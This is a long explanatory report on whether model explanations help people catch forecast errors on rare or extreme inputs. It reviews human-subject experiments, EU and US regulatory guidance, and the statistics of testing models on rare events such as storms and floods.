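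In a related experiment, Vascotto and colleagues plan to vary the accuracy of their frost network and how rare frost is in the data, and see how their measures of the explanations change. If explanations from a poor network were as stable as those from a good one, stability would not help tell the two apart.

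## Whether people catch errors on unusual inputs when shown explanations

An explanation could help an expert notice that a particular forecast is wrong, even if importance rankings don't predict a model's errors on rare events. Abubakkar and colleagues expect explanations to help grid operators in this way, but they leave testing this in a control room to future work. No published experiment seems to have tested global importance rankings with operators facing real rare events, although there may be one in the specialist literature on control rooms or weather forecasting. The closest evidence comes from experiments on apartment prices, X-rays, circuit boards and suspected fraud, in which people saw a formula, a heat map or a local attribution.

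### A visible formula and some unusual flats

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated what flats in New York had sold for, with the help of a linear model. One version of the model used two features:

$$\text{price}=350{,}000\times\text{bathrooms}+1{,}000\times\text{square feet}-260{,}000$$

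Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its prediction. A second version of the formula used eight features, and it was also shown to some participants and hidden from others. Everyone saw the same facts about the same flats, and the two versions gave the same rounded prediction for nearly all of them.

The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, even in a flat with one bedroom. To exploit this, the team invented a flat with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, which the model priced at about $1.5 million. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw a formula gave estimates closer to this inflated price than those who did not. The published test statistics imply an average difference of about $37,000, which is small but means that people who saw the formula corrected the error less. In the second experiment, which divided all prices by ten and had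 750 new participants, the difference was proportionally larger, about $6,700 on a prediction of $150,000.

The team also used a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which had sold for $649,000. The two-feature model predicted $1.19 million. Participants with a model estimated this flat's price less accurately than a comparison group without one, although the model had improved estimates for ordinary flats. Participants who saw the model's formula followed its prediction about as closely as those who had the model but didn't see the formula, but their price estimates were worse.

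In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates for every flat before they heard of the model. Seeing the model's formula made no significant difference to how well they corrected the model. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested a warning on flats with an odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula once again corrected the model less than those who didn't. With the warning, that difference was not significant, and people corrected the model more overall. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula distracted people from the flat itself, and they suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases and trigger such warnings.

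Seeing the two-feature formula did help people guess what the model would predict. The researchers also used the formula to work out which flats the model would misprice. A readable model may similarly help an engineer who has a week to study it before anyone relies on it, even if it doesn't help an operator who has minutes to make a decision.

### Heat maps from a biased diagnostic model

Clinicians had the same problem in a 2023 *JAMA* study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states judged whether patients with breathing failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each clinician assessed nine written cases with X-rays and saw a model's predictions for six of them. Of the clinicians, 226 also saw heat maps marking the parts of each X-ray that most influenced the model.

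Some of the predictions came from deliberately biased models, including one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, as the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes. The table gives the change in diagnostic accuracy, in percentage points, from a baseline of 73%.

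| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about a fifth of the accuracy that clinicians lost when they were shown the biased models' predictions. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice the fault, because the heat maps highlighted only areas unrelated to the illness. The study was an online survey, and clinicians may be more careful with real patients.

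Patients over 80 are common in hospitals, so this test examined whether people catch errors, but not whether they catch them on rare inputs. Errors on rare inputs may be harder to catch because the display may contain no sign of them. The biased model's heat maps looked wrong to anyone who knew where pneumonia appears, but the flat river model's SHAP values look sensible in a storm even when its forecast is far too low.

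### More trust and better-placed trust

If an explanation persuades people to follow a model more often, it has raised their trust. That trust is better placed only if they can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls this appropriate reliance. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance.

Suppose a model answers a yes/no question correctly with probability $q$. If people follow a share $a$ of its correct answers and overrule a share $c$ of its wrong ones, their own accuracy is

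$$A=q\,a+(1-q)\,c$$

Someone who always follows a model with $q=0.75$ is right 75% of the time without telling good advice from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with a model of this accuracy. Appropriate reliance was 61.8% when people saw only the model's overall advice, 63.9% when they also saw explanations in plain language, and 66.9% when they saw explanations together with separate advice from each type of data. All three figures are below 75%, so participants could have done better by always following the model. The improvement could have come partly from following the model more often, which is why the study reports $a$ and $c$ separately.

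Average accuracy is even less informative when errors are rare. If a model is right 99% of the time, people who stop catching its errors lose at most one percentage point of accuracy. They could more than make up for that by following its correct answers slightly more often. An experiment that measures only average accuracy could therefore show an improvement even if the explanations made people worse at catching errors on unusual inputs.

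Some experiments cannot detect over-reliance. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, all the diagnostic advice was correct, so any increase in agreement counted as an increase in accuracy, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) has a milder version of this problem. Its participants priced houses and tended to make larger errors on their own than when they followed the model, so a display could improve the average result just by making people more compliant.

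Questionnaires have a different weakness, which is that people may not act on the trust they report. In the first flat-price experiment, participants who saw the two-feature formula rated their confidence in the model 0.25 points higher, on a five-point scale, than those with the hidden eight-feature model. They did not follow its predictions any more closely. A behavioural measure called weight of advice compares a person's estimates before and after seeing the prediction:

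$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is the initial estimate, $u_2$ is the final one and $m$ is the model's prediction. Someone who first guesses $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of 0.5. The weight doesn't depend on what the flat is actually worth, so it measures how much the model influenced the person but not whether the person was right to rely on it.

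To measure that, researchers have to compare trust with the model's performance case by case. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) does this with 15 images of skin lesions. Members of the public rate their trust in each prediction and estimate its quality. They earn a bonus for accurate estimates, so they gain nothing by reporting high or low trust for its own sake.

### Where explanations helped

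The strongest results in favour of explanations come from experiments in which people inspected images. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two such experiments. In one, 48 Siemens factory workers looked for defects in 200 pictures of circuit boards. In the other, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 X-rays. Everyone saw a score from a model, and a randomly chosen group in each experiment also saw a heat map of suspicious areas. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of accuracy on images with a fault and accuracy on images without one.

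| Measure | Workers, score only | Workers, heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The workers followed more of the correct predictions and overruled more of the wrong ones. The radiologists improved only by following more of the correct predictions, and they overruled a smaller share of the wrong ones. But the last row is based on very few images, since the two models' accuracy figures imply that each was wrong on only about five images in its experiment.

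The workers could check the heat map by comparing the marked spot with a picture of a faultless board and seeing whether a component was missing. An X-ray is harder to check in this way because a shadow may or may not be a lesion. A flood forecaster who learns that rain contributed most to a forecast can check the rainfall data, but cannot check in advance whether the river will reach the predicted level.

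Even with images, explanations do not consistently help. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with a model's predictions. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, but the further gain was not significant. The review rates only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), people estimated ages from photographs. Seeing a model's predictions made their estimates about two years more accurate, but adding explanations did not improve them further, and the quality of the explanations had little effect. If people respond similarly to good and poor explanations, making an explanation more faithful may not improve their decisions.

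### SHAP charts for fraud analysts

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment most similar to an operator reading feature scores. Most of the team work for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. Thirty-seven people, including professional fraud analysts, decided whether cases were risky, completing 3,735 reviews across five datasets. Participants saw a model's score, either alone or with a bar chart of SHAP values and short written reasons based on them. The team tried eight versions of SHAP, which differ in how they fill in unknown features.

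No version of the explanation reliably improved accuracy. Depending on the version, the odds that an analyst decided correctly were between 0.76 and 1.19 times the odds without an explanation. These estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for the highest one runs from roughly 0.8 to 1.7, so the experiment does not rule out a useful gain. The odds that analysts reported higher confidence were between 1.02 and 1.58 times those without an explanation, and several of these increases were statistically significant.

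Participants' confidence was also a weak sign of the model's mistakes. With each additional unit of error in the model's score, the odds of a correct decision fell by 81%, but the odds of higher confidence fell by only 20%. Confidence dropped more clearly when the model's score was uncertain. That is a poor safeguard on extreme inputs, where extrapolation alone can make a model's score confident.

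Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also checked whether standard numerical tests of explanations, including tests of faithfulness, predicted how clear analysts found the explanations or how confident the analysts felt. None was positively associated with either, so a developer cannot choose a control-room display based on these tests alone.

The charts showed local attributions. A global ranking, by contrast, is the same for every case, so it cannot draw attention to anything unusual about the current one. It could help only an analyst who already knew when the model's usual reliance on a feature becomes dangerous.

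### Cases unlike the training data

The team in that experiment balanced the cases across the score thresholds that analysts use in practice, so although fraud is rare, the cases were not a sample of rare events. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, deliberately included cases that differed from the model's training data. For example, a model trained on older defendants might have to predict whether younger ones would reoffend. Participants predicted reoffending in two datasets, and in a third they predicted people's professions from short biographies.

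On familiar cases, people with a model's help tended to do worse than the model alone. On unfamiliar cases, they occasionally did slightly better than the model at predicting reoffending, and they agreed with fewer of its wrong predictions. But in the task with biographies, people agreed with the model more often on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) cites an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which people also relied on a model more on unfamiliar cases, where it performed worse.

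Liu and colleagues also let some participants change the inputs and see how the prediction changed, which is close to the direct testing that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. Participants found this more useful in some tasks, but it did not improve their performance. In the reoffending tasks, those who could change the inputs were more likely to fixate on age and race and less likely to identify the features that most affected the model's predictions. Such testing helps only if the user chooses informative changes and interprets the results correctly. Engineers who plan the runs in advance may do better than members of the public who experiment freely.

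Unfamiliar defendants and flats with too many bathrooms both require a model to extrapolate, but neither is an extreme event. Participants in the first flat-price experiment also saw the unusual flats within their first two dozen cases, and 14% of Senoner and colleagues' images contained a fault, more than inspectors and radiologists normally see. A grid operator might watch a model perform well for years before a storm like Uri, which could make the operator slower to doubt the forecast than any participant in these experiments. But a record storm is much harder to overlook than an extra bathroom, and an operator can consult colleagues and other forecasts before acting.

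## What should be shown before a model is relied on for rare events

An operator who cannot reliably spot a bad forecast from its explanation depends on the testing done before the model went into use. Laws and official guidance set some minimum standards for that testing, but very few of these standards concern rare inputs. None of the rules and guidance below requires anyone to check an explanation on such inputs.

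### Binding duties in the European Union

The main binding law is the EU's AI Act, which places its strictest duties on high-risk systems. The National Law Review lists credit assessment and critical infrastructure among the stand-alone high-risk uses, and medical devices among the regulated products that can contain high-risk AI. Under the Act, the company that develops a system is the provider and the organisation that uses it is the deployer.

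Articles 13, 14 and 15 matter most here. The transparency article, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu as *Article 13*, requires that deployers be able to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, the provider must also tell them how accurate the system was in testing and which known and foreseeable circumstances could affect that accuracy. Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, notice unexpected behaviour, stay aware of the temptation to rely on it automatically, and override or stop it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and gives backup plans as one way to achieve robustness.

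None of the three articles mentions rare or extreme inputs, and none requires a feature-importance ranking. Providers have to describe a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". The duty to disclose foreseeable circumstances comes closest to covering rare and extreme inputs. A record storm is foreseeable for a flood model. If the Swiss flood network counted as high-risk, a provider who knew that the network could not predict more than 73 mm of flow per day would probably have to disclose this. The duty is less clear for a provider who never ran the test that reveals this limit.

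These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, without changing the text of the three articles. A system already on the market by the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private lender could therefore keep using an unchanged credit model indefinitely without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

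The regulation also changed the definition of a safety component, which decides whether many infrastructure systems count as high-risk. Software that only improves efficiency or convenience does not qualify, but any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety does. A power-demand forecast would probably be exempt if a grid operator used it only to save fuel, but probably not if its failure could lead to blackouts in a winter storm.

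The AI Act's main requirements apply to aircraft systems only indirectly. EU officials must take them into account when they write aviation rules for AI safety components, so a developer's duties will depend on those later rules. For medical devices, the requirements will apply directly from August 2028, although the European Commission may limit any that medical-device law already covers at least as strictly.

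The legislators attribute the burden of complying partly to delays in technical standards, which are supposed to give providers practical ways to show compliance. Without them, a provider has to decide for itself what counts as an appropriate level of accuracy in a once-in-a-century storm.

### Advice for banks, insurers and other users

US bank regulators used to give more explicit advice about extremes. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told banks to evaluate extreme input values "to identify any boundaries of model effectiveness". It also called for testing models in scenarios outside the range of ordinary expectations.

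On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced that document, and the new one has no equivalent advice. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) includes outlier analysis among several ways to compare a model's output with real outcomes, and offers "interpretability measures" as an alternative for models whose theoretical basis is hard to evaluate. It does not explain how to apply either to rare inputs. The guidance covers conventional machine learning but not generative AI, and the regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, but they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

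The US standards agency NIST publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework for all industries. The 2023 version advises developers to document how far a system's performance generalises beyond the conditions they developed it for, and to show that it can fail safely outside those conditions. It also advises them to explain the model, but as a separate task, so a developer could follow all of this advice without examining the model's explanations for rare or extreme inputs.

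In February 2026, Raymond Sheh of Johns Hopkins University gave a talk on SHAP to a book club of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together US state regulators. The talk presented his own opinions, not regulatory policy. Sheh (2026), in *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation*, warns that SHAP can run a model on impossible cases. For example, to explain a prediction for a one-year-old, it may fill in a height of six feet, and the model's output for such a child is likely to be random. He also distinguishes explanations that justify one decision from those that let people predict other decisions, and puts SHAP in the first group.

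Sheh lists "calibrating" trust, as opposed to raising it, as one purpose of an explanation. He asks his audience whether they could define what a good or bad SHAP plot looks like. A reviewer could turn this into a test by writing down, before seeing any plots, which results would count against the model. For a flood model, one such result would be an importance score for rain that stays the same when rainfall doubles.

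### A reporting checklist for attributions

The most detailed advice on reporting attributions comes from the researchers Sarpong and Commey. Their *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes a ten-item checklist for any study that divides a prediction among its features. They call it a proposal because no professional body has adopted it.

The first three items define what the scores explain. A study would have to identify the model and the exact output, say what counts as a feature and how the charts display the scores, and give the baseline. The next four cover the calculation, including whether the method uses marginal or conditional replacement, which mathematical properties it has, and how much error its approximations introduce. The last three cover evidence about the scores. The study would run a sanity check, such as replacing the model's weights with random numbers to see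 whether the scores change. If the scores barely change, they cannot depend much on what the model has learned. The study would also report at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and list the known weaknesses that apply.

Sarpong and Commey's credit-risk example shows how short the answers can be. The model uses 14 features, and the baseline is 1,000 customers from the training data. Income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, so Sarpong and Commey warn that marginal replacement understates the two features' joint effect. A reader learns from this that some of the scores depend on the model's predictions for unlikely customers.

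The checklist would have required the Texas power-demand team to report a measure of faithfulness, which they did not do. But its main weakness for rare events is that no item mentions them. The first item covers whether scores describe one case or an average, but it doesn't distinguish an average over all days from an average over storms. No item requires retraining the model either, although Sarpong and Commey list uncertainty from training as an open problem. Researchers could honestly answer all ten items for the flat river model without running it on a day with more than 30 mm of rain.

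### Evidence to ask for

A careful reviewer would need to combine several kinds of advice and extend them to rare and extreme inputs. The table separates what published sources recommend, do or find from inferences based on their results.

| Evidence | Published basis | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of the tail | Lerch and colleagues show that selecting cases by outcome distorts the assessment | Fix the definition before seeing any results |
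| Performance in the tail, with its uncertainty | The Federal Reserve advises comparing outputs with real outcomes | Report the tail separately and count independent events |
| Attributions for tail cases | Sarpong and Commey ask for the baseline and the kind of replacement | Compute the scores on tail cases, with an ordinary storm as one baseline |
| Stability across retrained models | Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging over at least 25 models | Compare the models' predictions and rankings on tail inputs |
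| Effect curves with data counts | Flora and colleagues found that different curves agree where data are plentiful | Print the number of cases under each part of the curve |
| Tests on withheld extremes | Sun and colleagues withheld the strongest cyclones; the Federal Reserve and OCC advised testing extreme inputs | Withhold whole events, and also test beyond the record |
| A rule for using another method | The Federal Reserve suggests limits on use when validation is incomplete | Base the rule on inputs known in advance |

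Fixing the definition of the tail in advance prevents developers from choosing one that makes the model look good. Suppose a poor model has a 5% chance of passing by luck under any single definition. If its developers can try 20 independent definitions, it has a 64% chance of passing at least one. Real definitions overlap, so the chance would be lower, but still above 5%. Developers also have to specify whether the tail consists of extreme inputs, predictions or outcomes. For the Texas model, a rule such as "hours colder than 99% of the training data" would have selected cases by input rather than by outcome.

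Performance on rare events should be reported separately because ordinary cases dominate the overall figures. The New York crash model, for example, was 79% accurate but identified none of the fatal collisions. An average over rare events can also hide one disastrous forecast among many good ones, so the worst error should be reported beside the average, along with the number of missed events and false alarms.

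Attributions for tail cases can show that a model reacts to an extreme event through an implausible input. They should carry less weight than measured errors, because they describe the model's behavior whether or not its predictions are right. They also need a stated baseline, because the scores are relative to it. On the flat river model's 200 mm day, rain gets a sizeable score against an average day but zero against a 30 mm storm, because the extra 170 mm made no difference to the prediction. The method of replacing feature values matters too, because impossible combinations like Sheh's six-foot infant are especially easy to create when one feature is already extreme.

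Retraining a model with different random seeds shows whether its response to a rare input is determined by the data or varies with the seed. This check doesn't require any real outcomes, so developers can run it on storms larger than any on record. If 25 equally accurate models predict very different floods from the same storm, a sensible-looking feature ranking is not a good reason to rely on any one of them. Agreement among the models is weaker evidence than disagreement, because models of the same design can share a fault. For example, retraining the New England demand model with a new seed would not make its trees respond to cold below their lowest threshold.

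Effect curves show where a model's response bends or reverses, and the counts show how many cases support each part of the curve. For example, the earthquake model's strange result for shallow groundwater is based on 21 sites.

Withholding extremes from training comes closest to the situation that worries the user, where the model meets an event stronger than any it has learned from. Developers have to withhold whole storms, because a model trained on some hours of a storm can learn about the rest from them. The result applies to the training procedure more than to the final model, which will normally learn from all the storms. It also covers only a limited step beyond the training data. A model that learned from storms of up to 50 mm and predicted a 100 mm storm well might still fail at 200 mm. For storms stronger than any on record, developers can only run the model on invented storms and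 compare its response with physical limits, as Li and colleagues did.

A rule for switching to another method protects users from failures that the other checks miss. The rule must not depend on the model's output, because a model whose predictions have a ceiling, like the Swiss flood network, might never trigger it. Forecasters could instead switch when the expected rainfall exceeds, say, the tenth-largest storm in the training data, or when the combination of rain and snow is unlike anything in it. Switching too early would sacrifice accuracy, because the network was much more accurate than the established hydrological model in ordinary years. The replacement method also needs testing on extreme events, because it may fail on them too.

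The switch, or at least a warning, should be automatic. SHAP charts did not reliably help fraud analysts make correct decisions, but people in one of the apartment-price experiments corrected the model more when they saw a message that an apartment was unusual.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose a model has been through $n$ extreme events without a failure. "Failure" needs a definition, such as underpredicting demand by more than 5%. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the events are independent, the chance of a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

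$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. A single failure raises the bound by roughly half.

| Independent events | Upper bound with no failures | Upper bound with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 14 | 19% | 30% |
| 142 | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

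The Texas study covered 142 extreme events in two years but reported only average errors, so the number of failures is unknown. Even with no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2%, which would mean one or two failures a year at 71 events a year. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would require about 3,000 events without a failure, or about 42 years of data at the same rate.

These figures assume that each event is a separate test. The Texas filter flagged individual readings, and several could belong to the same cold spell. Suppose the 142 readings came from 14 spells of about ten hours each. If the model gets the first hour right because it handles that kind of weather well, it will probably get the next nine right too, so those nine hours add little evidence. In the extreme case, where the model gets either every hour of a spell right or every hour wrong, there are only 14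 tests and the bound is 19%.

Most real cases lie in between. A common approximation for the effective number of cases is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of cases in each cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. With ten hours per spell and a correlation of 0.5, the 142 hours are worth about 26 independent ones, and the bound is about 11%. The same correction applies to the records that a single heatwave sets at many neighbouring places.

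The bound also applies only to events like those in the test. If the 142 events were mostly moderate cold spells, getting all of them right would not limit the failure rate in a storm as severe as Uri. Adding more cases of the same kind would make the estimate more precise, but it still would not cover stronger storms. A large test set therefore cannot replace tests on withheld extreme events and runs on conditions beyond the historical record.

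### Limited use when the evidence is missing

Developers could reasonably object that almost no model would meet such demands. If each of the 196 Swiss basins floods severely about once in ten years, together they produce about 20 such floods a year. Collecting 3,000 would take roughly 150 years, and many would not be independent, because neighbouring basins often flood in the same storm. The same shortage of events limits tests of physics-based models. If a regulator insisted on a bound of 0.1%, forecasters might have to give up tools that work better than the alternatives, including the AI models that predicted heat records more accurately than the leading European ensemble.

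Comparing two methods takes much less evidence than proving one of them safe. Suppose forecasters run a new model and the existing one on the same five independent storms, and the new model is more accurate in all five. If the two were equally good, this would happen only about 3% of the time (1 in 32). Five storms could therefore be enough to prefer the new model, provided that nobody selected them after seeing the results. They would not show that it is safe, because a model that is usually better could still make a rare, enormous error that outweighs its earlier successes.

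The amount of evidence needed can also depend on how the model will be used. The Federal Reserve advises matching the rigour of testing to a model's importance. If a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, the Federal Reserve advises informing the relevant people of its limitations and then restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. A flood agency could similarly use a new model on ordinary days but run it only in the background during storms, when decisions would follow the established method. As results accumulate, the agency could rely on the model in a wider range of storms. A model that only schedules maintenance crews could go into full use much sooner than one that controls floodgates.

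Monitoring for failures cannot replace those limits, because it is slow when events are rare. If a model fails in 10% of extreme spells, the agency needs 29 independent spells for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, which takes about four years at seven spells a year. If the model fails in 1% of spells, the agency needs 299 spells, or about 43 years. Monitoring the inputs gives a faster warning, because the agency can see immediately when the weather moves outside the tested range.

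If the agency limits its use of the new model, it has to maintain two systems and train its staff in both, and it may miss the better model's benefits in the storms where they would be greatest. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC accepted deliberate caution as a way to manage uncertain models but warned banks not to use it as an excuse to leave them unimproved. Running the new model in the background reduces the risk of neglecting it, because after each storm forecasters can compare its unused forecast with what the river did.
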